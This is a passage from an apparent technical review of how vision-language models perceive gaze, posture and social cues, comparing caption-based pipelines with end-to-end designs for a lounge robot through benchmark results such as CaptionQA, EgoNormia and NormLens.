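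In another example, a screenshot from a video game, the question was about the seeds in the player's hand. Neither caption mentioned them. Qwen3-VL-4B's caption also misidentified a wooden block in a tree as a hanging sign with no readable text. The captions alone don't show whether the models failed to detect the seeds or detected them but left them out. To find out, someone would have to ask each model about the player's hand while it still had access to the image.

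### Measuring the loss with CaptionQA

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison on a large scale, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images cover four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and Embodied AI, which consists of first-person recordings, indoor scans and robot recordings. For each domain, they listed the information an application might need, and three OpenAI models wrote questions about each item.

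Yang and colleagues wanted to remove questions that could be guessed without the image, so they had a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, try each question ten times and discarded those it got right too often. Two vision-language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the remaining questions against the images. People reviewed any question on which either model disagreed with the intended answer or flagged a problem.

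In the main test, a VLM writes a caption without knowing the questions. Qwen2.5-72B then answers them from the caption alone. On all but yes/no questions, it may also reply that the caption does not contain the answer. For comparison, the VLM answers the same questions directly from the image. The table gives the results for the Embodied AI domain, with captions written from the simple prompt "Describe this image in detail." The figures in the image column were calculated by adding the published loss to the published accuracy from captions.

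| Captioner | Correct from the image | Correct from its caption | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 84.2% | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.1% | 57.1% | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.2% | 48.4% | 41.8 |

All seven models in this comparison lost more points in Embodied AI than in any other domain. GPT-5, for example, lost only 5.0 points on shopping pages. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer captioners may lose less.

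Most of the loss seems to come from omission. Qwen2.5-72B marked the answer as missing from the caption for about 9% of questions with GPT-5's captions, 36% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 44% with those by LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model. By a rough calculation from the published scores, outright wrong answers stayed at about a tenth or less for all four models, so the weaker captions were mainly less complete and only slightly more misleading. The same models answered 86% to 98% of the questions from the images, so they could usually find the detail when asked about it.

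Two features of the test complicate this reading. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select the questions, most of which were included because both models had answered them correctly from the image. This probably raised their image scores and therefore their measured losses. It also removed many questions about details these models cannot see, so the test is better at detecting omissions than failures of perception. Second, the VLM answers from the image, but a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers from the caption, so some of the lost points may come from Qwen's reading mistakes rather than gaps in the caption.

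A model's score on questions about images is a poor guide to how well it writes captions. Across all four domains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but about 17 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions. (The paper's introduction gives this difference as up to 32 points, which in its tables is the difference between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.) In Embodied AI, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the images but lower with the captions. Someone choosing a captioner for the lounge robot should test its captions rather than rely on ordinary image tests.

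### Longer captions and longer instructions

Asking for longer captions helps with omissions, up to a point. When Yang and colleagues asked for very short captions, the models wrote 21 words on average, compared with 317 for the simple prompt. Using GPT-5's captions, Qwen2.5-72B answered 41.4% of the Embodied AI questions correctly from the very short versions and 84.2% from those written with the simple prompt. Across all the models and types of question, switching from very short captions to the simple prompt raised accuracy by about 34 points.

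Asking for a "very long and detailed" caption raised the average length to 471 words but improved accuracy by only 0.35 points. Accuracy changed by less than two points on every type of question. Individual models varied more. In Embodied AI, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's captions became about 7 points more useful, and GPT-5's became about 4 points less so. Beyond a few hundred words, most captioners seem to add more about things they have already covered, or details irrelevant to the questions.

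For Embodied AI, Yang and colleagues conclude that the missing details require better visual understanding than current models have. Their own comparison with the images seems to contradict this, because a model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly from the picture has enough visual understanding for most of them. It lacks a way to identify which of the details it could report will matter.

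Telling the captioner what to cover mostly lowered accuracy. In a further condition, the prompt listed the categories of information that the questions came from and asked the model to describe the image under each one that applied. These captions were the longest of all, yet accuracy fell in 23 of 25 question types compared with the "very long" prompt, by 10.8 points on average. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, GPT-5 fills in each category with a short phrase that mentions the topic without describing it properly.

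They also suggest that a list may lead models to make things up. The figures fit better with captions leaving out information, because the share of questions that could not be answered from the captions rose by 8.8 points on average, which would account for most of the drop in accuracy.

A lounge robot's developer could run into the same problem when asking for gaze and posture. But the prompt in this experiment listed many categories, most of them irrelevant to any given picture. A prompt that asked for only two or three things, such as where each person is looking and how they are sitting, might work much better, but the experiment didn't test one. The effect also depended on the model. On Embodied AI captions, switching from the simple prompt to the list raised accuracy from 57.1% to 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 78.1% to 61.7% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, one of the strongest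 open models in the test. A developer who uses a form-like prompt, as in the robot captioning system described earlier, would need to check that it helps their captioner.

### How little CaptionQA covers people

CaptionQA has no category for where people are looking. Its list of useful information for the Embodied AI domain includes whether a person is present, what kind of interaction is going on (such as handing the robot an object), and whether the person and robot are working together, but not gaze or posture. The list for everyday photographs comes closer, with activities such as running and sitting, and an entry for nonverbal communication that gives gestures and body language as examples. Yang and colleagues don't discuss a separate result for that entry.

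The nearest evidence is indirect. In everyday photographs, captions scored an average of 88% on preserving the type of scene, but only 52% on orientation and 45% on distance. In Embodied AI, questions about the current activity averaged 82.5%, while questions about the properties and positions of objects averaged 65.3%. Many of the cues in the lounge involve orientation and distance, such as which way two heads face and how far apart they are. If the pattern carries over to people, a typical caption would record that two people are talking on a sofa but might well leave out how close together their heads are. These scores don't measure gaze or posture directly, so those results have to come from other tests.

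A caption can name every object in view and still leave out the state of one of them. One of the hardest questions in the collection asks whether an umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed. None of the models' captions led to the correct answer, although anyone looking at the picture could presumably tell.

### Problems that fit into words

Captions look more useful in other experiments. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes caption the images in ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems whose answers software can check. An 8-billion-parameter text-only reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family then tried to solve the problems from the captions. It solved 66.1% of the problems with captions from the 3-billion-parameter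 model, 70.4% with 7 billion, 75.1% with 32 billion and 75.3% with 72 billion.

A fairly small language model that never received an image could solve three quarters of these visual problems. Larger captioning models wrote more useful captions, but the two largest hardly differed, perhaps because the remaining errors came from the language model's reasoning.

Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that good captions can replace images in reasoning. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they report neither a score for the same problems with the images nor a blind baseline, so we can't tell how much information the captions lost. The captions may also have had an unusual advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, the captioner receives the question along with the image and writes a description detailed enough to answer it. If it did so here too, it could use the question to select relevant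 details, but a robot's captioner often has no such guidance.

How much a caption leaves out also depends on the type of problem. A geometry diagram contains a few labeled points, lines and measurements, and a careful paragraph can reproduce nearly all of it, so I(Y;X|C) in the inequality can be close to zero. A caption can't describe a lounge that completely, but the robot needs only the few facts that bear on its behavior, so a caption can still be good enough if the captioner picks them out.

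Models can still misperceive images that they see for themselves. In the same paper, Tu and colleagues sorted the mistakes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, when it received the images directly. They attributed 51.3% of the mistakes to perception, such as misjudging a curve or misreading a chart. That is a larger share than Rezaei and colleagues found in their norm tests, although the two studies used different models and ways of sorting errors.

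### Replacing stored images with captions

Kim and colleagues tested captions written before the question was known. They studied software agents that store images and text from past activity and later answer questions about them. A robot asked about yesterday's visitors would face the same problem. The material included computer screens, simulated household tasks, a video game and images from people's daily lives.

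The researchers began with 580 questions and removed 45 that a model answered correctly without any stored material. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then judged whether the stored material contained everything needed for each answer, reading the dataset's reference captions in place of the images. With one of the storage systems, it judged the material sufficient for 245 questions.

Next, Kim and colleagues replaced the images for these 245 questions with new captions of three to six sentences. They prompted the models to describe each image so that someone who couldn't see it could answer questions about it. GPT-6 Luna rated the material still sufficient for 67.3% of the questions with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, and for 60.8% with captions by GPT-4o-mini. In most of the other cases, the captions kept part of the necessary information. Both captioning models are small and their captions were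 fairly short, so these results are not the best that captioning can do. The percentages also depend on a single language model's judgment.

Qwen3-VL-4B answered 53.9% of the 245 questions correctly from the original images, 48.6% from its own captions, and 46.9% from GPT-4o-mini's captions. That is 13 to 17 fewer correct answers with captions, and some of the difference could be due to chance. The captions left out necessary information for about a third of the questions, yet accuracy dropped by only 5 to 7 points, probably because the model was already failing to use much of the information in the images.

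When the dataset's reference captions replaced the images, the same model's accuracy rose to 75.6%. In a related test, where people had selected the relevant material in advance, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 70.2% with the images to 91.6% with the reference captions. Kim and colleagues had kept only questions that GPT-6 Luna judged answerable from these captions, which favored this result. In the examples they print, the correct answers are also close to the captions' wording. The experiment therefore suggests only that when a deciding detail is in the text, models can use it more easily there than in the picture, not that captions are generally better than images.

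Combining captions with images did not help, at least when the captions were ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 52.1% when given its own captions along with the images, slightly below its score with the images alone. A caption by the same model adds no new information about the scene, so it could have helped only by making existing information easier to use, and these captions often left out the relevant detail.

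For the lounge, the reference captions are the more encouraging comparison. A language model would probably find it easier to act on "Her head is turned toward the robot, but she is looking past it at the door" than on a picture in which her eyes are four pixels wide. However, a model would first have to write that caption from the same picture.

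## Gaze, posture and other subtle cues

An end-to-end model receives an image that includes the woman's eyes, but this helps the robot only if the model uses them. If the model judges from the direction of her head alone, it makes the same mistake as a language model whose caption left out her eyes. Experiments on gaze suggest that many vision-language models do something close to this. The evidence on posture, distance and body language is more mixed.

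### What each cue tells a robot

Gaze shows what a person is attending to. It can also reveal whether they are about to speak, what they are referring to, and what movement they intend to make, according to *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

Head direction is easier to see than gaze because a head covers far more of the picture than an eye. It usually roughly matches gaze, but people can glance sideways without turning their heads. Body orientation changes more slowly and helps show who is with whom. If two people on a sofa have turned their shoulders and knees toward each other, they are probably still in a conversation even when one glances up. The robot could then come a little closer, but it shouldn't start talking.

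Posture can indicate what someone is about to do or whether they are awake. A person leaning forward with both hands on the armrests is probably about to stand up and needs room, and a person whose chin has dropped to their chest may be asleep. The distance between two people suggests how private their conversation is, and the robot's distance from them affects whether it seems to be waiting or intruding.

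Everyday words describe these cues coarsely. "She looks toward the robot" could mean that a woman is facing the robot and looking at it, or that she is looking at the door behind it. "Sits" could describe someone dozing, lounging or about to get up, and "close together" could mean twenty centimeters or a meter. A captioner can write a more exact description only if it first detects these differences.

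### Photographs in which head and eyes disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested gaze recognition under controlled conditions. They took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table with two, three or four objects on it. In each photograph he looked at one object, and a VLM had to pick that object from a list.

In one set of photographs, the subject held his head however he liked. In another, his head and eyes pointed at the same object. In the third, he pointed his head at one object, kept it still, and looked at each of the other objects in turn. Photographs in this set with the same head position differed only in the direction of his eyes, so a model had to use his eyes to tell them apart.

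The researchers also varied the camera angle and the spacing of the objects. Each photograph came with 16 differently worded prompts, so each of the five VLMs in the main study answered 21,760 questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for photographs in which the man held his head freely.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
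| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2, using its gaze function | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GazeLLE is a vision model trained specifically to locate what people are looking at, and Moondream2 is a small VLM with a separate function for this. The other four VLMs in the main study scored about as low as GPT-5.2. In an earlier round, 94 of 111 VLMs did not do significantly better than guessing.

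The comparison with people is slightly inexact because the 59 human participants saw photographs from a pilot study, which showed two women and different objects. Zhang and colleagues consider the two collections about equally hard. The prompts told the models to answer with only a letter, without written reasoning, and GPT-5.2 always complied. A model that reasoned at length first might do better, but prompts that told the models to find the face, then the eyes, and then trace the line of sight made almost no difference.

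### Following the head

GPT-5.2 chose the right object in 45% of the photographs where head and eyes agreed, but in only 28% of those where they differed. A small part of this gap probably comes from the design. When a table has four objects, head and eyes can agree in four ways and differ in twelve, so the photographs where they differ include more of these harder tables.

Other results suggest more clearly that GPT-5.2 follows the head rather than the eyes. One analysis covered photographs with three or four objects in which the head and eyes pointed at different objects, and counted only answers that named one of those two. GPT-5.2 picked the object the head faced 62% of the time when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together. A model that could read the eyes well would hardly ever pick that object. When photographs differed only in the man's eyes, GPT-5.2 gave the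 same answer for all of them 58% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues found what they call a head-orientation bias in every model they tested. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B effectively ignored the eyes, while GPT-4o and InternLM-XComposer2 responded to them somewhat but relied mainly on the head. The models made larger errors when the objects stood closer together, so they weren't simply guessing.

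Several simpler explanations don't fit the results:

- **Trouble matching names to objects.** A related VLM, Moondream3, located a named object wrongly only 25 times in 8,000. Telling GPT-5.2 the order of the objects from left to right raised its accuracy by just 2 percentage points.
- **Pictures that were too small.** People did well with pictures of 448 × 448 pixels. On a sample of 100 photographs, GPT-5.2 scored about 39% at that size, 34% at 896 × 896 and 39% at 1024 × 1024.
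- **Difficulty finding the eyes.** This can't be the only reason, because the models also did poorly when the direction of the much larger head gave away the answer.
- **Models that were too small or too old.** Among the VLMs in the first round, neither the number of parameters nor the release date predicted accuracy.

The researchers also argue that dividing an image into squares can't be the only cause, because GazeLLE has the same bias. This argument is weaker, since GazeLLE's encoder also divides images into squares.

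They think the main cause is training data. Most photographs on the internet probably show people whose heads and eyes point roughly the same way, so a model can do well by relying on head direction. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE on 70% of their photographs, including those from the pilot, and set aside 20% for the final test. Accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% where the head and eyes pointed in different directions, from 62.8% to 70.0% where they pointed in the same direction, and from 65.2% to 76.8% where the man held his head freely.

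This supports the explanation, because the same network improved when trained on different examples. But 34.2% is only slightly better than guessing, and the test photographs showed the same people and objects as the training photographs. GazeLLE is also not a VLM, so the experiment doesn't show how much similar training would help one.

Nobody has measured how often people's heads and eyes point at different things in daily life. Zhang and colleagues expect small differences to be common, since moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head.

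### The woman in the armchair

The woman in the lounge, like the man in the hardest photographs, has her head turned toward one thing and her eyes on another. A model with this bias would probably conclude that she is looking at the robot or its tray. In an end-to-end design, the robot would then drive up and offer her a drink. A pipeline that used the same model to write captions would make the same mistake, because the caption would describe her as looking at the robot.

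The bias does no harm when her head and eyes both point at the tray. But it would lead the robot to make the opposite mistake with a guest who faces the window and keeps glancing at the tray, leaving them waiting.

Gaze is probably harder to read in the lounge than in the experiment. The photographs showed one person against a plain background with few possible targets, whereas the robot's camera captures a whole room. Even people chose the wrong object in about a quarter of the photographs with four objects. A robot should therefore treat a single reading of someone's gaze as uncertain and look for a second sign, such as a nod or a longer look, before it approaches. When the right action depends on someone's gaze, misperception could cause a much larger share of errors than it did in the norm tests by Rezaei and colleagues.

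### Ordinary photographs and newer models

Models do better on ordinary photographs, where head direction usually shows where someone is looking. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 489,000 questions and answers built from 124,000 photographs in which annotators had already marked what someone was looking at. Some questions ask for that object, its direction from the person, or its exact position in the image. Others describe a person ambiguously, and the model should reply that it can't tell who is meant.

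On a sample of the test questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct one of eight directions 57.5% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 48.8%, and GPT-5 43.6%. Their average errors were 29, 41 and 45 degrees, respectively. An answer 45 degrees off could easily point to the tray when the woman is looking at the door.

On the full test, fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right direction from 33.4% to 85.6%, and cut its average error from 58 to 9 degrees. The direction scores are more reliable than the object-naming scores because Wang and colleagues calculated the correct directions from points that people had marked, while a VLM wrote the reference descriptions of the objects and also graded the answers.

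A high score on such photographs doesn't show that a model uses eye direction. The photographs in VL4Gaze come from the GazeFollow collection, on which GazeLLE and Moondream2 had already matched human performance. Yet both models followed the direction of the head when the eyes pointed elsewhere. The fine-tuned Qwen model may have learned to do the same.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide scores for newer models in *LookAnything*. They tested 33 VLMs on about 8,000 questions about 6,143 images, and also trained their own, LookAnything, which has only 2 billion parameters. During training, it also learned to predict how far away each part of the scene is, where the person's head is, and which area they are looking at. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of multiple-choice questions.

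| Model | What the person is looking at | Direction, out of four | Eye contact with the camera wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.5% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.0% | 57.3% | 82.4% |
| LookAnything | 76.4% | 86.3% | 84.7% |

Newer models have improved at direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.5% on the same questions, 21 points below Gemini 3.7 Flash. The question about eye contact is closest to what the lounge robot needs to know. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it wrong about one time in six, and the model trained on gaze did hardly better. These scores also don't separate where the head points from where the eyes look. People who look into a camera usually face it as well, so the woman in the armchair could be one of the few cases the models get wrong.

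Models also have trouble when someone is looking at something outside the picture. The correct output is that the target is out of frame. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 at recognizing this, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for LookAnything. If someone is looking at the door but the robot's camera doesn't show it, a model may choose something visible instead, such as the tray.

For the pair on the sofa, the robot mainly needs to know whether they are looking at each other. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard et al., 2026) compared VLMs with specialized gaze models. The VLMs were far behind at finding the exact point where someone was looking, but much closer at judging relations between people, such as mutual gaze and shared attention. A VLM may be able to infer some of these relations from the situation, since two people who sit facing each other and talk are probably also looking at each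 other.

### Posture

Models can recognize broad types of posture without special training. *Language as a Label* (2025) tested this on still images of everyday postures, comparing models that match images with written labels against a method that first estimates the body's position. The image-and-text models' confidence matched their accuracy better, and their top label stood out more clearly from the others. The pose method was still a workable alternative where written labels were of limited use.

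A label such as "sitting" is too coarse for the lounge, where everyone is sitting. Training on body positions may help with finer distinctions. *LLaVA-Pose* (2025) describes an older VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples that included keypoints, the coordinates of points on the body such as shoulders and knees. The fine-tuned model answered questions about complex poses and actions much better than the original, and outperformed newer general models such as InternVL3-8B. GPT-4o graded the answers in the comparison with the original model, so that evidence is weaker than results from a test with known correct answers.

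These results don't show whether a model would detect that the pair on the sofa had stopped leaning toward each other and sat back. Researchers could test this by photographing the same two people in both postures with nothing else changed, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the eyes.

### Where people are and how they move

Distance and movement should be easier to judge than gaze, because whole bodies are large in the picture. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 60 scenes that robots had recorded on a university campus. Each scene lasted 2.5 seconds, and the average number of people was six or seven. A tracking program estimated where each person was. The researchers then numbered the people in the images and added a map of the scene from above.

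Some of the 4,968 questions are about positions in a single image, and others are about how people move or whether they and the robot are affecting each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. A model's score is the share of these people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over the questions. Because people often disagreed, a model that always chose the most common answer to each question would score only 0.74.

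| | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Program with hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average individual person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The best of the five VLMs, o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than an average person did, but a program that applied simple rules to the tracked positions did better. The VLMs also had this position data, through the numbered images and the map, so they apparently used it less effectively. But the questions suit such a program because they are mostly about who is in whose way. The program could measure the gap between two people on a sofa but couldn't distinguish a private conversation from two strangers sharing a seat. The VLMs tested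 are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Another result favors putting a scene into words before judging it. In the main test, the models' earlier answers about positions and movement stayed in the prompt when they reached the social questions. When Munje and colleagues removed these answers, GPT-4o's score on the social questions fell from 0.47 to 0.35, and Gemini 2.0's fell from 0.63 to 0.58. End-to-end models can also describe a scene in words before judging it.

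### What the picture adds to the words

Some tests give models both a conversation's transcript and its images, so researchers can see how much the images contribute. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) used 943 multiple-choice questions, such as why an audience is laughing, about 145 one-minute videos of people interacting. The models received one frame per second and no sound.

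Qwen2-7B, a language model that received only the transcript, answered 64.6% of the questions correctly. LongVA, a video model built on the same language model, scored 65.4% with both the transcript and the video. The difference was not statistically significant, so LongVA got no measurable benefit from the video. Other models did benefit, with Qwen2-VL reaching 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 82.1%, close to the roughly 85% that people achieve.

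Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 79.2% without the transcript, which suggests it can infer a lot from expressions, gestures and the setting. But some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out from their wording alone, and the experiment had no blind baseline, with neither video nor transcript, to check this.

Mathur and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' written descriptions of 50 of the videos. One of the six ratings measured how well the description covered people's appearance, expressions, actions and body language. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all six, with a total of 26.1 out of 30. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 23.2, about the same as GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 14.8, though it had answered 68.4% of the questions correctly with the transcript. As in CaptionQA, a model's accuracy on questions was a poor guide to the quality of its descriptions. Because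 one rating combines body language with appearance, a description could score well on it and still leave out where someone was looking.

Models made for robots don't necessarily use images better. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Gemini specialized for robots, on recordings of social robots telling stories with people at home. When asked whether the robot had made a social error, behaved skillfully, or done neither, the model scored 29.6% from the transcript alone and 31.1% when it also received one still image. Both scores are below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

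On the other task, identifying social attributes of the interaction such as engagement, adding the image lowered the score from 38.2% to 34.2%. Weiner and Korpan suggest that a still image may draw the model toward plainly visible cues and away from attributes that require inferring someone's state of mind, but they call this speculative. They report no margin of error for these scores, so both changes could be due to chance. A single frame may also have missed the moment that mattered. In five other recordings, replacing the still image with video changed two of the model's answers, which is too few to tell whether video helps.

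### Adding a gaze or pose estimator

In either design, a separate program that estimates gaze or body position could supply a cue that the VLM misses. In a pipeline, a developer could add a line to the caption, such as "head toward the robot, gaze probably toward the door". An end-to-end model could receive the same line with the image, or an image with an arrow drawn from the woman's eyes.

Models don't always make good use of such additions. In tests by Munje and colleagues, the top-down map raised GPT-4o's score on the social questions from 0.42 to 0.47 but barely changed Gemini 2.0's. A written statement may work better than a drawing, but their experiment didn't compare the two.

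The estimator also has to track the direction of the eyes rather than the head. Before its additional training, GazeLLE found the right object in only 15.7% of the photographs where the head and eyes pointed in different directions, which is worse than guessing. With this estimator, the robot would probably receive a precise but wrong report that the woman is looking at the tray. Developers should therefore test a gaze estimator on pictures of people whose heads and eyes point in different directions, taken with the robot's own camera at its working distances.

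## Which design judges norms more accurately

Two studies have tested both designs on the same questions about norms, with opposite results. In the 2023 study, the best pipeline beat the best end-to-end model by about 33 percentage points. In the 2025 study, most models did better when they saw the video than when they read a caption of it. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 pipeline had a far better language model than the end-to-end models did, an advantage the 2025 pipeline usually lacked.

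### NormLens, 2023

The earlier results come from NormLens, a set of photographs paired with actions that Han and colleagues had people judge as okay, wrong or impossible. The results are clearest for the 934 pairs on which all annotators agreed.

In the pipeline, the VLM BLIP-2 captioned each photograph, and a language model judged the action from the caption. The blind baseline gave the same language models the action without the caption or photograph. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three possible answers, so each answer counts equally however common it is.

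| Language model | Action only | Action and BLIP-2's caption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.2% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT | 42.2% | 63.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 33.7% | 36.4% |

The end-to-end models scored far below GPT-4 with captions. The best of them, a version of InstructBLIP, scored 41.9%. BLIP-2 scored 39.8% when it judged the photographs directly, and LLaVA scored 34.3%.

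These scores are averaged over the three answers. Measured the same way, always giving the most common answer, "impossible", would score 33.3%, the same as random guessing. It would be correct for 42.5% of pairs (397 of 934), which is higher than any of these scores, but that figure isn't averaged over the three answers.

The best end-to-end model, InstructBLIP, beat guessing but labeled nearly every action acceptable. It correctly judged 98.6% of the acceptable actions, 24.6% of the wrong ones and 2.5% of the impossible ones. GPT-4 showed almost the same pattern when it received only the action, so InstructBLIP performed much as if it had no photograph. With captions, GPT-4 correctly judged 73.7% of the acceptable actions, 61.5% of the wrong ones and 88.9% of the impossible ones.

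BLIP-2 is the most useful case because both designs used it. GPT-4 judged about three quarters of the pairs correctly from BLIP-2's captions, but BLIP-2 itself got only 39.8% right from the photographs. It must have extracted a lot of relevant detail that its much weaker language model couldn't turn into correct judgments.

The gap nearly disappears when the two designs use the same language model. Vicuna-13B scored 42.1% with captions, and a version of InstructBLIP that contains Vicuna-13B scored 39.0% with photographs. Both scores were close to the 39.9% that Vicuna-13B got without any view of the scene.

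Han and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on examples written by ChatGPT. Afterward, Vicuna-13B scored 55.6% with captions, and LLaVA, which also contains Vicuna-13B, scored 49.7% with photographs. The two systems have different vision models, which could account for the remaining 5.9-point difference. Most of the 33-point lead seems to have come from GPT-4 rather than from captions.

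### When better descriptions lowered the score

In a test by Han and colleagues, a pipeline that used ChatGPT as the reasoner became less accurate on average when given better captions. Replacing BLIP-2's captions with the reference descriptions that came with the photographs lowered ChatGPT's average across three categories of action from 63.9% to 60.7%. It identified more of the wrong actions (80.2%, up from 71.1%), but fewer of the acceptable ones (59.7%, down from 67.7%) and fewer of the impossible ones (42.1%, down from 52.9%).

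Han and colleagues conclude that a pipeline's judgments depend heavily on its vision model. The mixed result may also come from how they made the dataset. ChatGPT helped invent the situations, and the researchers kept those it judged to be wrong. People later judged more than 70% of these situations to be okay or impossible. Given an exact description, ChatGPT may simply have repeated its original judgment.

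The scoring also treats all mistakes alike, although some matter much more for a robot than others. For example, the annotators called climbing the Eiffel Tower wrong because it is dangerous and a form of trespassing. GPT-4, working from a caption, answered that it was impossible without equipment and authorization. InstructBLIP called it okay because it is possible. Both answers count as errors, but a robot that followed GPT-4's answer would not climb the tower.

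### EgoNormia, 2025

The later results come from EgoNormia, the test by Rezaei and colleagues that includes the hiker stuck in mud. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos filmed with wearable cameras. The model chooses the camera wearer's best next action from five options, including "none of the above", and then chooses the best justification. The main score counts only questions where both choices are right, and people score 92.4%.

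In the caption condition, all the models received Gemini 1.5 Flash's descriptions of the clips instead of the video. In the video condition, they received one frame per second, arranged in a grid as a single picture. The table gives the share of questions for which a model got both the action and the justification right, as reported in the version published at the ACL conference. A dash means the paper gives no score.

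| Model | Question only | Caption | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | – | 37.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 23.9% | 25.5% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | – | 53.9% |

Five of the six models tested with both video and captions did better with video. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained the most, even though it had written the captions itself. The best score from captions was 41.5%, by o3-mini, a text-only OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score from video, 53.9%.

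With captions, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored below the 25.3% that always choosing the same option would score. A language model wrote each wrong option to be the right action in a slightly different scene. This probably explains the low scores, because a model that relies on the wording can easily pick a wrong option.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because scores changed between versions of the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the top score in Rezaei and colleagues' earlier preprint, at 53.7%, but has 50.3% in the published version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's video score fell from 36.0% to 25.5%, which removed most of its advantage over the model's caption score. Claude also refused to answer 8.5% of the video questions, and these refusals counted as errors.

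How the images were supplied mattered almost as much as the choice between captions and video. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3% with the grid, but only 32.3% with an ordinary video file and 30.5% with the frames as separate images, about the same as its 30.7% with captions. On choosing the action alone, it still did clearly better with the video file than with captions, 48.9% to 37.3%. A developer comparing the two designs should therefore try several ways of supplying the images before concluding that captions are better or worse.

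### Picking out every acceptable action

Rezaei and colleagues also asked the models to list all the sensible actions, not only the best one. The score is the number of actions on both the model's and the annotators' lists, divided by the number on either list. If the annotators accept two actions and the model lists those two plus another, it scores 2/3.

On this task, captions often did better than video:

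| Model | Question only | Caption | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.0% | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.6% | 54.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-4o scored 66.0% from captions, higher than any model scored from video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was best at choosing a single action, scored 46.4%. People scored 85.1%.

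This task may be closer to what a robot needs. In the lounge, the robot could acceptably wait near the sofa or approach the woman slowly. It mainly has to avoid unacceptable actions, such as moving between the two people who are talking. But GPT-4o scored 55.9% without any information about the scene, so a model can do much of this task by recognizing actions that are usually reasonable. A caption may be enough to rule out the few that don't fit the scene, but choosing the best of several reasonable actions takes finer detail.

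### Why the result reversed

In 2023, an end-to-end model had to reason with its own language model, which was usually small, while a pipeline could use GPT-4. By 2025, GPT-4o and the Gemini models could take both text and images. EgoNormia compares GPT-4o reading captions with GPT-4o given the video, so the pipeline no longer has the better language model for reasoning.

InternVL 2.5 is an exception that supports this explanation. It scored 15.1% from video and 15.3% from the question alone, so it apparently couldn't use the grid of frames at all. Captions more than doubled its score. Like the end-to-end models of 2023, it had a language model that could reason about the scene once something else had described it in text.

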